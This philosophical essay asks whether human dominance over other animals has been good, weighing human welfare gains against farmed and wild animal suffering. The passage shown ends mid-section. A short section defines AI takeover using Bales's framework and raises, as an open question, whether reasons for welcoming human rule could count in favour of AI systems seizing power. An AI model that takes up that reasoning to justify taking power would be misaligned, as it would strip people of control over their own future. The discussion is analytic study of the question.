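# Whether human dominance over the world has been good, and what the answer implies for AI takeover

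## What the question asks: dominance, goodness and the comparison

Human dominance is the ability of humans to decide what happens to the rest of the living world, whether or not it resists. It is recent in evolutionary terms. In *Dominion*, the philosopher Hugh Desmond traces it from *Homo erectus*, a marginal predator in East Africa some two million years ago, through the domestication of animals and grains about 10,000 years ago, to the engines of the last 250 years. Most people think this rise was good. Philosophers who write about animals, the environment and the long-term future disagree about whether it was, and those who think it was disagree about why.

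The dispute took on new relevance when researchers began to discuss AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems might seize power from humanity. Some of the reasons people give for welcoming human rule might apply equally well to other rulers. But much of the disagreement about both humans and AI comes from people using the same words to answer different questions, so the terms need clarifying first.

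### What dominance is

Desmond describes the relation between humans and other animals as one in which humans make the decisions and animals are subject to them. Rhinos and mosquitoes can kill people, but they don't re-engineer landscapes to keep people out, which is roughly what farmers do to pests. Nor do dogs plan how humans should breed. Desmond is equally firm that kindness doesn't change the relation, because humans still decide which species to list as endangered and how to protect them. Dominance in this sense doesn't imply blame, since it includes running a good animal sanctuary as well as running an abattoir.

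Dominance also does not require independence. Humans would not survive the collapse of agriculture or the climate. A writer on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics compares this to the position of a lord of the manor, who was still lord of his peasants even though he could not have survived a revolt by all of them at once.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. One person has *power over* another to the extent that they can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. A person has *power to* when they are capable of a broad range of actions, above all those that go into building a good life. Bales has persons in mind, so applying the distinction to animals stretches it. Power over describes our control of an ox at the plough well enough, but it fits badly when a company clears rainforest to grow soybeans.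 The company doesn't get the monkeys there to do anything. It uses its power to grow food, and the clearing affects whether the monkeys survive. Bales sees the same thing happening between people, and quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that whoever alters the physical world alters the conditions of existence for others too. Human dominance includes both kinds of power, since people can decide an animal's fate by commanding it or by remaking the place where it lives.

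"Power over" always means that somebody is subject to it, but "power to" can grow without anyone losing out. In Bales's example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains wealth and the patients gain health, so all of them can do more. A person who praises human dominance for medicine and plentiful food, and another who condemns it for caging animals, may therefore be looking at different kinds of power, and each may be right about the kind they have in view. In practice the two kinds are hard to separate, because much of medicine rests on experiments on animals.

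Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over others. "Dominance" does not imply illegitimacy, and whether human dominance was legitimate is among the things in dispute.

### How far it extends

The weight of the world's mammals gives a rough idea of how far human decisions reach. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues, 2025) estimates the combined weight, or biomass, of all living humans, domesticated mammals and wild mammals over that period. The table gives the results in millions of tonnes, with some detail from *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), a press release from the researchers' institute, the Weizmann Institute of Science.

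| | 1850 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals, land and sea | about 200 | about 60 |
| Marine mammals alone | about 130 | about 40 |
| Humans and domesticated mammals | about 200 | about 1,100 |

Wild mammals' share of total mammal biomass thus fell from about half to about a twentieth. Using an earlier study by the same group, Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts today's total at 36 per cent humans, 59 per cent livestock and pets, and 5 per cent wild mammals.

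The figures for humans and livestock are the most reliable, since the team built them from extensive population data, including the United Nations' figures and a historical database called HYDE. For whales, seals and other marine mammals, it used a model based on population estimates and catch records. For wild land mammals, it searched the literature for old counts. Where it found none, it assumed that the biomass of the species had stayed constant since 1850, as Nautilus reported in *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025). This assumption is the weakest step. If those species have declined, as many better-recorded ones have, then there was more wildlife in 1850 than the team estimated and the real fall was steeper. The press release gives a 70 per cent fall in wild mammals, while the paper's abstract says only "more than 2-fold". The abstract's cautious wording is the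 safer one to use, given the state of nineteenth-century records.

Ecologists have also argued over the present-day figure for wild land mammals, which the group puts at about 20 million tonnes. Santini and colleagues multiplied local population densities by the size of each species' range and got 55 million tonnes for 158 species alone. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues objected in *Reply to Santini et al* (2024) that researchers mostly study animals in places where they are plentiful, and that the method implies twenty eastern grey kangaroos for every human in Australia. The objection looks strong. Even if Santini's number were right, wild mammals would still be a small share of the total, about 8 per cent instead of 5.

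Weight is still an indirect measure of dominance. Cattle account for 38 per cent of mammal biomass, slightly more than humans do, but cattle don't dominate the world. There are so many of them because people want them. Industrial hunting cut marine mammal biomass by about 70 per cent, and it began to recover after the International Whaling Commission halted the industrial hunting of great whales in 1986. Human decisions caused both the decline and the start of the recovery. Biomass also doesn't measure welfare, since the same weight of cattle could be contented or wretched animals.

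### Four things "it was good" can mean

Someone who calls human dominance good may be making any of four claims. The most modest is that it was *good for humans*, meaning that people have on the whole lived better because of it. A person who deplores the treatment of animals can still accept this claim, because it concerns only human welfare.

A larger claim is that human dominance was *impartially good*, meaning good when everyone's interests count alike. Utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the welfare they contain, assess this by adding up the welfare of every animal that can feel pleasure and pain. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, rejects this addition. On this view, everything good is good for someone, there is no standpoint from which to rank the creatures for whom things are good, and goods cannot be added across creatures. If so, when humans gain and hens lose, there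 is no further fact about whether the world as a whole improved. Korsgaard still holds that humans must treat an animal's good as absolutely valuable, but does not derive that obligation from a total.

Most people think that, other things equal, a plague that kills a million is worse than one that kills ten. This is awkward to explain without adding up harms across persons. So the impartial claim is worth keeping, but whoever makes it needs some account of how one creature's good compares with another's.

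The third claim is that human dominance was *rightful*, meaning that humans were entitled to take and hold this power. Good results don't settle that, just as a burglar who invests the stolen money wisely and gives the profits to a hospital has still committed burglary. Political theorists in the republican tradition, who understand freedom as not living at another's mercy, have applied this idea to animals. Allen and von Essen, in *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, argue for freeing animals from human domination, though not from humanity as such, and Canavan (2026), in *Interspecies Freedom*, develops an account of freedom on which humans and other animals could flourish together without domination. Cases are harder to judge when the power happens to benefit those who live under it. Bales discusses two tests for these cases. The stricter one, which Bales favours, counts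 power over someone as domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit, while the more lenient one requires only that the person does in fact benefit. If a sheep lives well only because healthy sheep give better wool, its owner dominates it by the strict test but not by the lenient one.

Finally, people may mean that they are glad of it. Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, explains how far being glad of something can differ from thinking it good in the other senses. A young mother may have been wrong to conceive when she did, but she now loves her child and cannot wish the decision undone, because the child would not exist otherwise. Her love does not make the decision right after the fact. Wallace also argues that people who affirm what they love are committed to affirming whatever was historically necessary for it, which for all anyone knows includes atrocities.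 Everyone alive today descends from people who hunted, cleared land and herded animals. By Wallace's argument, anyone attached to their own family is committed to affirming whatever part of that history the family's existence required, but this affirmation does not show that the history was good in any other sense.

The four can differ, as an invented case shows. Farmers with decent land move into a neighbouring valley because they want more land, poison its wolves and fell its woods for pasture. They prosper, but the animals lose much more than the farmers gain. The clearing is good for the humans but impartially bad. It is also not rightful, at least if wanting more land doesn't entitle anyone to kill for it. A century later, a woman whose grandparents met at the valley's market is glad of the clearing, because she would not have been born without it. If the farmers had instead been starving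 with nowhere else to go, many would say they had every right to clear the valley, even though the animals would have lost just as much.

### Compared with what

Calling human dominance good also means comparing it with some alternative. In *Good and bad actions* (1997), Alastair Norcross argued that consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, cannot satisfactorily explain what makes an act good if it takes the most natural approach. Results are better or worse than the results of some alternative, and two people who agree on every fact can have different alternatives in mind. Any such problem is greater when judging ten thousand years of history than when judging a single act. The alternative used for comparison is called the baseline, and there are at least four candidates for human dominance.

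One possible comparison is with a world that never had humans. People have this world in mind when they wonder whether the planet would have been better off without them, but what it would contain is partly guesswork. Our World in Data estimates that there were about 120 million tonnes of land mammals 100,000 years ago, nearly all of them wild. However, *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that such figures rest on very uncertain inputs and that most people who repeat them ignore this.

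Another baseline is a world in which humans exist but are not dominant, and are one clever predator among several, much as *Homo erectus* was. This is the comparison to use for judging the value of dominance itself. Desmond thinks that humans cannot now avoid being dominant, which matters a great deal for deciding what to do next but rather less for judging what has already happened.

Another baseline is a world in which humans held the same power but used it more kindly. Desmond's own ideal, in which people look after animals somewhat as an adult looks after a child, is an example. A critic who compares the record with this baseline objects to how humans have used their power, and may not object to their having it.

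The last possibility is that some other species became dominant instead. Nobody knows what that would have been like, but it is the baseline closest to the question about AI takeover, because it isolates whether it matters that the rulers were human.

Some made-up numbers illustrate how much depends on the choice. Each figure is the total welfare of a group, and "other animals" includes the members of the other dominant species.

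| World | Humans | Other animals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dominance as it happened | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| No humans | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Humans without dominance | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Kinder human dominance | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Another dominant species | 1 | 13 | 14 |

On these figures, human dominance was impartially good compared with a world without humans or one where humans never became dominant, but bad compared with a kinder version of human dominance. It comes out level with dominance by another species, although the difference between those two worlds is enormous for humans. Of all the worlds in the table, the actual one is the best for humans and the worst for other animals. Different numbers would give different verdicts, and nobody has the real ones. Anyone persuaded by Korsgaard will decline to fill in the table at all, since every cell adds together the welfare of many separate creatures.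 The zero for human welfare in a world without humans is also contentious, because philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist have missed anything.

### AI takeover

An AI takeover happens when AI systems themselves seize power in a way that leaves humanity unable to decide its own future. The term does not cover two other ways people might lose control through AI, which Bales sets aside. In one, a few humans use AI to rule the rest. In the other, AI makes the world so complicated that people can no longer understand or steer it.

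Bales distinguishes three losses that humans could suffer: domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the means to build decent lives, such as food, shelter and company; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. These can occur separately. Humans might keep the Earth and live well on it while AI systems decided the future of the rest of the galaxy. This would be disenfranchisement without incapacitation, though Bales grants that some people would not call it disempowerment. Bales also leaves open how bad such losses would be, noting that a cruel dictator losing control differs from a democratic public losing it.

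If human dominance was good for reasons that would apply to any sufficiently capable and flourishing ruler, those reasons might also count in favour of an AI takeover. If it was good only for humans, or only from the standpoint of loyalty to humans, the reasons would not count in favour of a takeover. If it was bad because of what happened to the creatures who had no say in it, humans have reason to fear ending up in the same position.

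## The common judgement and what humans have gained

The belief that humans are entitled to rule other animals is much older than the belief that their rule has turned out well. In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes humans in the divine image and gives them "dominion over the fish of the sea", the birds, the cattle and all the earth. Desmond finds similar stories among the Seneca of North America, in which the Sky Woman taught a boy to hunt, and among the Yao of Malawi and Mozambique, in which a chameleon let people learn to make fire and hunt. Desmond attributes such stories to the real danger that wild animals posed to Bronze Age people, who saw any power over them as a gift. But according to Literary Hub's *How the feeble human biped came to dominate the natural world*, people have exaggerated the threat from wolves, bears and big cats ever since farming began.

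Readers of Genesis have long disagreed about what dominion permits. God tells the first humans to subdue the earth, but gives them only plants to eat and doesn't allow them meat until after the Flood. In the second chapter, God puts Adam in the garden to till it and keep it. People who understand dominion as stewardship cite that verse. On their reading, humans answer to God for how they treat animals, as a farm manager answers to the farm's owner. Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher, went further and denied that other creatures exist for the sake of humans.

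Many Americans think humans can both rule the Earth and care for it. *Religion and views on the environment* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66 per cent of US adults think God gave humans a duty to protect the Earth, 57 per cent think God gave humans a right to use it for their own benefit, and 54 per cent think both. Only 3 per cent accept the right without the duty.

Aristotle reached a conclusion like that of Genesis without appealing to a divine command. In the *Politics* he argued that nature makes nothing in vain. Plants are there for animals to eat, so the other animals must be there for humans, who turn them into food, clothing and tools. He went on to defend war against people he thought nature had intended for slavery, which is a reason to be wary of his reasoning. Being useful to something is also different from existing for its sake. Humans are useful to tapeworms,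 for example, but don't exist for their benefit. Since Darwin, biologists have explained the fit between animals and their food by natural selection, which does not design one species for the benefit of another.

Francis Bacon made the idea practical in *Novum Organum* (1620). He held that humans lost both their innocence and their dominion over nature at the Fall, and that religion could partly restore their innocence and science could partly restore their dominion. He argued that nature can be commanded only by obeying it, so power over nature has to come from understanding it. Bacon thought it nobler to extend humanity's power over the universe than to seek power for oneself or one's country, since this would benefit everyone, by which he meant all humans. The power he described is mostly what Bales calls "power to".

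People who rely on Genesis or Aristotle claim that human rule is rightful, and bad results wouldn't refute that. Bacon also promised that people would live better, which evidence can support or undermine.

### The secular version

Most modern defenders of human dominance repeat Bacon's promise without the theology. For a while, many of them relied on evolution instead. Desmond quotes Julian Huxley, the biologist who became UNESCO's first director general, writing in 1946 that only in humans had evolution produced "the full flowering of mind and spirit". Desmond objects that Huxley assumed that the interests of one species outweigh those of a million others. Huxley was also a eugenicist, and ranking living things by how far they had progressed did great harm once people applied it to each other.

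A milder version calls humans an evolutionary success because they are numerous and widespread. Desmond has some sympathy with this view and thinks people can be proud of having coped with drought and disease, but doesn't think this excuses exploitation. As an essay in Nautilus points out, though, people who talk this way measure success by ecological dominance. If success means dominance, then "dominance was good because humans succeeded" is circular.

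The strongest version appeals to how people live rather than to evolution. Their children survive, they have enough to eat and they can read. Its defenders also deny that humans spoiled an earlier harmony. Roots of Progress' *The surrender of the gods, part 2* points out that every organism competes for resources and that some species eat others alive. This weakens the case for leaving nature alone, but it doesn't show that humans made things better for anyone except themselves.

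Not everyone accepts the secular turn. When Desmond wrote that nobody can now believe that humans are privileged creations, Mind Matters (2024) replied that the human mind has no history, and that however far back one goes, human ancestors were already trying to make spheres out of stone. Others reject the favourable verdict. Do the Math's *Human Supremacy* (2024) says that "we become monsters" by distancing ourselves from animals.

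### How far people hold it today

The surveys that come closest to the question measure attitudes to human extinction, to putting humans before animals and to mastering nature. None of them asked whether human dominance has been good. Everyone who answered was also human, so the results may be biased in favour of humans.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, got somewhat lower figures. In two American samples (185 and 251 people) and a Chinese one (143), 66 to 70 per cent called extinction within the next hundred years bad, 7 to 9 per cent called it good, and the rest thought it neither. Schubert and colleagues offered only "bad" and "not bad"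 as answers, which may explain part of the difference.

People's reasons matter more here than the totals. Schubert and colleagues described three outcomes to 257 British people: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order from best to worst. Those who did were then asked whether more is lost between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Only 23 per cent chose the second and third, even though only the third outcome ends humanity's future. In another group, who were told that humanity would go on to a very long future, better than today in every way, if it survived, 77 per cent chose the second and third. An American sample showed the same pattern, with 19 per cent choosing them without that information and 67 per cent with it.

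So when people call extinction bad, most of them seem to be thinking mainly of the deaths. That tells us little about their view of human dominance, since a person can want everybody rescued from a sinking whaling ship and still be against whaling. A more relevant finding is that Coleman and colleagues' participants gave the loss of all human progress as one of their strongest reasons for thinking extinction bad. This suggests that they value at least some of what humans have done with their power, although some of them could have been thinking of music or the law rather than dominance over the world.

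The studies of humans and animals have a similar limit. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) presented 250 Americans with descriptions of humans with mental impairments and chimpanzees trained to unusual abilities. Both had a deadly disease, and there was medicine for only one. The study stressed that all of them could suffer equally. When the human and the chimpanzee had the same, higher level of mental capacity, 78 per cent said the human should get the medicine. When the chimpanzee was more capable, 66 per cent still chose the human and 14 per cent chose the chimpanzee.

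The researchers then gave 253 other Americans a less realistic case, in which some chimpanzees had human or even superhuman minds. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacities, support for the human fell to 53 per cent, while 29 per cent chose the chimpanzee. Mental capacity therefore mattered to these participants, but less than being human did. The preference also appears outside America. *Children prioritize humans* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021) cites a worldwide study of dilemmas about self-driving cars, in which sparing humans over animals was one of the two strongest preferences.

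People's answers vary much more when the question is about value in general. *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count* reports that many respondents rated an animal as equal in value to a human, while many others gave it no comparable value.

None of this shows that people think humans should rule. A father who would save his own daughter before a stranger's child needn't think she should be in charge of other children. In *The Psychology of Speciesism*, Caviola treats such findings as purely descriptive and leaves the moral question open.

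Most people reject mastery of nature when researchers ask about it directly. VoxDash's *Human beings should master nature vs coexist with nature* reports that, of about 78,000 respondents to a 1990s round of the World Values Survey, 17 per cent thought humans should master nature and 83 per cent thought they should coexist with it. But the answers depend heavily on the wording. In a survey of 901 Americans published by Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics, only 6 per cent thought that people must conquer nature to be happy, while 57 per cent thought they must make use of it.

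"Coexist" is also an easy answer, since it commits nobody to anything. Desmond points out that Americans, Australians and Argentinians eat more than 100 kilograms of meat per person per year, roughly as much as in 1970. Most people seem to accept the benefits of dominance and put humans first in an emergency, but don't like the sound of mastery. We can only guess how they would judge the whole history if somebody explained it and asked them.

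### What humans have gained

The evidence that people now live better than their ancestors did is very strong, at least for the last two centuries.

| | 1800 or earlier | 1990 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who die young | nearly half before adulthood | about 9% before age five | under 4% before age five |
| Life expectancy at birth | under 30 years | about 64 years | about 73 years |
| People in extreme poverty | about three-quarters | about 43% | about 10% |

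The oldest figures for child deaths come from *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* (Volk and Atkinson, 2013), which collected death rates from hunter-gatherers and historical societies. In both, about a quarter of babies died in their first year, and nearly half of all children died before growing up. The fall since then may be the greatest gain in the record. Since 1990 alone, the under-five death rate has dropped by about 60 per cent, according to WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)*.

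The historian James Riley estimated the life expectancy figure for 1800, and about nine-tenths of the rise since then came after 1900. Many people died as small children, which lowered the average, so a life expectancy of 30 did not mean that people were old at 30. Gurven and Kaplan, in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (2007), found that foragers who reached adulthood most commonly died at around 72.

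The poverty figures are the least reliable. The two recent ones use the World Bank's line of $3 a day, but the figure for the early nineteenth century comes from the economic historian Michail Moatsos, who estimated how many people could afford basic food, heat and shelter. It is hard to put a money value on what a family consumed when it grew or caught most of its own food. Sullivan and Hickel, in *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (2023), looked at wages, heights and deaths instead, and concluded that severe poverty was not the normal condition of humanity before modern growth. They think it often spread with conquest and colonial rule. If they are right, part of the later progress was recovery from harm that some humans had done to others, but this would not cast doubt on the fall in child deaths.

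Hunger has also fallen, though not steadily. UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026) reports that 645 million people were hungry in 2025. That is 7.8 per cent of the world's population, down from 8.6 per cent in 2022. In Africa the figure is 20 per cent. About 2.7 billion people worldwide cannot afford a healthy diet.

Humans have thus gained on average, but some have gained much less than others. In sub-Saharan Africa, 71.6 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five, nearly 14 times the rate in Europe and Northern America. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) reports that most of the 4.9 million deaths of young children in 2024 were preventable by proven, low-cost means, and that the rate of improvement has slowed by more than 60 per cent since 2015. The gains may also be temporary. Desmond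 worries that humans are hastening their own downfall by exploiting ecosystems, in which case it is too soon to conclude that dominance has been good for them.

### What farming did to farmers

The last two centuries are a small part of the history of human dominance. Farming was a much earlier step, and a very large one, because farmers decide which plants and animals will live on a piece of land. The first farmers seem to have been less healthy, on the whole, than the foragers before them, which suggests that more power over nature does not reliably make people better off.

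Jared Diamond made this case famous in a 1987 essay, *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*. Skeletons from Greece and Turkey suggest that men averaged about 5 feet 9 inches at the end of the last ice age and 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, maize farmers had many more tooth enamel defects and more signs of anaemia than earlier inhabitants. Diamond blamed a narrow diet of starchy crops, the risk of famine when a crop failed, and crowding, which spreads disease.

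Height depends on ancestry as well as food, and the farmers who spread across Europe were partly a different population from the foragers. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) therefore used ancient DNA to estimate how tall each of 167 prehistoric Europeans should have been, and compared the estimates with heights calculated from their bones. Relative to these estimates, early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than the people who came before them. After a further correction for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically significant. This supports Diamond, but less strongly than the Greek and Turkish skeletons do on their own.

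Damaged bones are also hard to interpret. Wood and colleagues, in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), observed that a disease marks a skeleton only if the person lives long enough for the marks to form. Scarred bones might therefore belong to people who survived illnesses that quickly killed their neighbours. This objection applies better to scars than to height, and it is unlikely to explain away the evidence from so many sites. Early farming probably worsened health in many places, though nobody can say precisely by how much.

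Living with animals may have worsened people's health. Measles, for instance, shares an ancestor with rinderpest, a disease of cattle, and probably reached people from their herds. So for thousands of years, humans gained power over other species while many people grew shorter and sicker. They kept farming because it fed more people from the same land, and once the population had grown, they couldn't all go back to foraging. The average person hardly gained from this, though anyone who thinks that a larger number of poorer lives is an improvement can still call it a gain.

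### How much dominance had to do with it

By the time people took up farming, no other large animal could compete with them, and hunters had probably helped to wipe out mammoths and giant ground sloths. For nearly all of the next ten thousand years, people could kill, breed or drive off almost any large animal, yet nearly half their children still died young. Dominance over large animals can't be the only reason that child mortality eventually fell.

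In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston concluded that between 75 and 90 per cent of the rise in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s came from something other than income growth, such as vaccines, insecticides and better public health. Income growth, which helps people eat better, accounted for the rest. Preston had compared national income with life expectancy in different decades and found that people in the 1960s lived longer than people at the same income level had in the 1930s. Shattock and colleagues (2024) estimated that vaccines have saved 154 million lives since 1974 and account for 40 per cent of the fall in infant deaths worldwide.

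Institutions matter too. Most of the children who died in 2024 died of causes that doctors already know how to prevent. They lacked a clinic or a government able to run one, and more human power over the rest of nature would not have provided either.

Dominance may deserve some of the credit along with science, though, because killing mosquitoes and wiping out smallpox are themselves ways of deciding what happens to other living things. One could say the gains came when humans dominated microbes as well as mammals. I suspect this is part of the judgement's appeal, since almost nobody minds the eradication of the smallpox virus. But it also means that the best evidence for dominance comes from the part of it that troubles people least.

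Power over larger animals also made some of these gains possible. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine of 1796 came from cowpox, a disease that milkmaids caught from their herds. Scientists depend on farmers for food, and farmers grow it on land that used to support other species. Desmond argues that modern housing, transport and hospitals all depend on humans taking over space in this way. Much of medicine also depends on animal experiments, and Desmond cites estimates that researchers used about 115 million animals in 2005 and 192 million in 2015. If governments banned animal testing, doctors would have to give up many risky new treatments or try them on people first.

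How much credit dominance deserves therefore depends on what it is compared with. It probably deserves a good deal compared with a world in which humans had remained one clever predator among several, because it is hard to see how such people would have developed laboratories. The case is much weaker compared with a world in which humans held the same power but used it more kindly, since most of the gains in the table would survive if people had kept the vaccines, sewers and wheat fields but treated their animals far better. For example, protecting children from measles does not depend on keeping hens in cages.

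## The cost to other animals, and whether it outweighs the gains

The harm to caged hens is a small part of what human dominance now does to other animals. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data, reports that people slaughtered more than 85.4 billion land animals in 2023, about ten for every human alive. That was 1.79 per cent more than the year before, roughly twice the rate at which the human population grew. The great majority were chickens. Green Queen, a food news site, gives recent yearly figures of 73 billion chickens, 4.3 billion ducks, 1.4 billion pigs, 600 million sheep and 322 million cattle. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* points out that such totals leave out the male chicks that egg producers kill because they will never lay eggs.

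Nobody knows how many fish people kill, because the United Nations publishes catches by weight. *How Many Animals Get Slaughtered Every Day?* (Roser, 2023) gives a daily count for each of the main land animals (202 million chickens, for example) but describes any figure for fish as highly uncertain. Fishcount, a project that estimates numbers from catch weights, gives a total of up to 2 trillion wild fish and 124 billion farmed fish a year, according to Plant Based News. *Longtermism and Animals* (Browning and Veit, 2025) gives 1 to 3 trillion wild fish and about 90 billion farmed ones. Even 1 trillion fish a year would be more than ten times the number of land animals killed.

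### How farmed animals live

Farmers raise most meat chickens in windowless sheds with less than a square foot of floor per bird. Breeders have selected them to grow so fast that many go lame. Laying hens in conventional cages each have less room than a sheet of A4 paper. Many breeding sows live in stalls too narrow to turn round in, without material for the nests they have a strong drive to build. The philosopher Todd May, in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, quotes an animal welfare group's account of American pig farms, where workers take piglets from their mothers at three or four weeks and often castrate the males without pain relief. Many farmed fish and shrimps suffocate in air.

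Many cattle and sheep spend much of their lives at pasture, and those lives may well be worth living. But Green Queen reports an estimate that 74 per cent of farmed land animals, about 23 billion at any one time, are on factory farms. Browning and Veit think it highly likely that most animals in such conditions experience more suffering than enjoyment.

Defenders of farming sometimes reply that these animals would never have existed without it. This is true, but it helps the defence only if the animals' lives are good. Otherwise it makes things worse, because farmers are creating animals that will suffer. Browning and Veit add that anyone who wanted to fill the world with happy animals would not choose farming, since large colonies of contented mice would cost far less.

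The number of farmed animals will probably keep rising. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* projects that in 2033 people will slaughter 11 billion more meat chickens than in 2023, 19 billion more farmed fish and 230 billion more shrimps. It also projects 4 trillion more farmed insects, though this estimate is very uncertain (1.7 to 13.3 trillion).

### The species humans have wiped out

Humans were harming wild animals long before factory farms. Our World in Data's *Wild mammals have declined by 85% since the rise of humans* (2021) reports that more than 178 species of large mammals, including a 200-kilogram wombat, went extinct around the end of the last ice age. Researchers have long debated how much of this was due to a changing climate, but most of the evidence now points to humans as a main cause, chiefly through hunting. The extinctions tended to come after people arrived on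 each continent, at a time when fewer than 5 million humans were alive.

Later arrivals did similar damage. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand around 1300 and hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within about two centuries. European sailors first described Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that could weigh several tonnes, in 1741, and hunters had killed the last known one by 1768. Farming then replaced hunting as the main threat because it destroys wild animals' habitat. The world has lost about a third of its forest in the last 10,000 years.

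A Queen's University Belfast study of population trends in about 71,000 species found that nearly half were declining and very few were increasing. That is a poor record, but a species can decline for a long time without coming close to extinction. The finding therefore doesn't establish that nearly half of animal species are in danger of dying out, as Plant Based News' *‘Sixth Extinction’ Reaching New Heights, Study Warns, But There’s Still Time* reported.

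It is hard to say who loses when a species disappears, because a species doesn't feel anything and the last moa lost no more by dying than any other moa had. Some people think that a species or an ecosystem has value apart from the welfare of its members. In an essay for Literary Hub, May describes driving through the mountains of North Carolina in autumn and coming to think that the forest would be good even if nobody were around to see it. For anyone who agrees, each extinction counts against human dominance. Those who care only about welfare have to ask whether the lives that humans prevented would have been good ones.

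### Why fewer wild animals might be better

Most wild animals die very young. An ocean sunfish can carry hundreds of millions of eggs, but in a steady population, only two of a pair's offspring on average survive to replace their parents. The others starve, fall ill or get eaten, mostly within days. Biologists call animals that reproduce this way r-selected, and nearly all insects and fish are more or less of this type. If dying hurts, and a two-day-old animal has had little chance to enjoy anything, then most lives that begin in the wild may be bad. Browning and Veit cite several writers who draw this conclusion, beginning with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng in 1995.

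If they are right, clearing a forest prevents more suffering than it causes, at least in the long run. The effect of human dominance on wild animals, which looks like its greatest harm, could then be its greatest benefit.

Brian Tomasik, an independent writer on reducing suffering, tried to estimate the size of this effect in *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering* (2016). He began with a scientific review that put the decline of invertebrates at 45 per cent over forty years. That figure comes from an index of many populations, and such an index can fall much faster than the total number of animals. In an example Tomasik borrows, 5,000 lions fall to 4,500, 500 tigers to 100 and 50 bears to 5. The average decline is 60 per cent, but the total number of animals falls by only 17 per cent.

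Tomasik cautiously assumed that humans had reduced the number of insects by only 10 per cent. There are about 10^18 insects (a billion billion), so humans would be preventing 10^17 years of insect life every year, or about 14 million for each of the 7 billion people then alive. A rough check based on forest loss gave a similar reduction. Forests have shrunk from 46 per cent of the world's land before industrialisation to 31 per cent. If a hectare of forest has one and a half times as many insects as a hectare of other land, this alone would have reduced the number of insects by 6 per cent.

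How the reduction in wild-animal suffering compares with the suffering on farms depends on which animals count, and how much. Among mammals and birds, Tomasik supposed that humans had prevented about 50 billion wild ones from existing and kept 24 billion on farms, each suffering perhaps twice as much as a wild one, so the two effects nearly cancel. If insects are included and weighted by their number of neurons, the reduction in wild suffering is about a hundred times as large as the suffering of farmed birds. But if animals are weighted by body weight, the suffering of cattle alone nearly matches the whole reduction in insect suffering.

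Tomasik is not sure that the number of small animals has fallen. The best-known studies use insect traps that catch mainly flying species, and the number of mites and other soil animals may have stayed the same or increased. Plant growth, which ultimately feeds all these animals, has fallen by only about 5 per cent.

In *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog considered effects over millions of years and concluded, with about 65 per cent confidence, that humans reduce wild suffering in the long run. Small, fast-breeding animals may recover best from a mass extinction, and a warmer world may suit insects, so human damage might eventually lead to more of them. But Bentham's Bulldog gave more weight to how slowly ecosystems recover. Fossil plankton indicate that ocean communities stayed unstable for nearly 2 million years after the extinction that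 killed the dinosaurs, and that the number of species took about 10 million years to recover.

Even 65 per cent confidence, which is low, may be too high. Much of the essay's evidence concerns the variety of species, and a reader commenting on Bentham's Bulldog objected that one species can have more members than five others combined. The blogger replied that variety is the best available guide to population sizes in the distant past. Another reader found an arithmetic error. The essay says that each dollar given to certain charities prevents a trillion years of insect life, but its own figures give a trillion years for each human life saved.

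The more basic objection is that nobody has shown most wild lives are bad. A biologist wrote to The New York Review of Books that animals spend most of their time going about their business peacefully, and that constant stress would kill them. This is a good point about animals that grow up. A deer might live for six years and take an hour to die. For the death alone to outweigh the life, that hour would have to be about 50,000 times as bad as the average hour was good.

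The same reasoning doesn't apply to a fish that dies on its second day. But a newly hatched fish has a barely formed nervous system, so its death may involve little or no suffering. Browning and Veit accept that suffering in the wild is widespread, but doubt that it exceeds the good experiences there. Nobody knows how good or bad these lives are, or even whether humans have reduced the number of the smallest animals, so human dominance could have greatly harmed or greatly benefited wild animals.

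### A worked sum

Farmed animals are easier to assess, because their numbers are better known and the direction of the effect is clearer. Even so, people who want to compare their losses with human gains need some way of putting a chicken's welfare and a person's on one scale. Grilo (2025), in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, does this with a simple formula:

**total welfare = number of animals × moral weight × average welfare**

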